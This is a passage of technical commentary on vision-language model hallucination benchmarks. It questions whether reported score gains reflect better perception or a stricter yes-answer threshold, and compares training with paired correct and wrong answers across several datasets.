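Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift to better perception. The gains on CV-Bench support this to some extent, since a lower yes-rate can't raise scores on multiple-choice counting questions. But a stricter cut-off for answering yes can raise scores on paired tests like NaturalBench without better perception, as it apparently did when Chan and colleagues redistributed attention. The model that shifted most towards no also gained the most on NaturalBench, and POPE scores hardly changed except for Qwen2-VL-2B. When a model verifies whether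 an object is present, most of the change may therefore come from a stricter cut-off. A shift past the balance point also makes missed objects likely, but Wadhawan and colleagues did not publish separate error rates.

The wrong answers seem essential. When the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was trained on the correct answers alone, its NaturalBench score fell to 13.7 and its POPE score to 83.9. Poorly matched pairs can also do harm. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored only 78.9 on POPE after training on RLAIF-V, an earlier set whose paired answers differ far more in wording. Wording can't be the only cause, because the model scored 86.2 after training on CSR, whose paired answers differ even more.

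When Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on DASH's images, they reported both error rates. The first version of the training data reduced false approvals but made the model miss more small objects.
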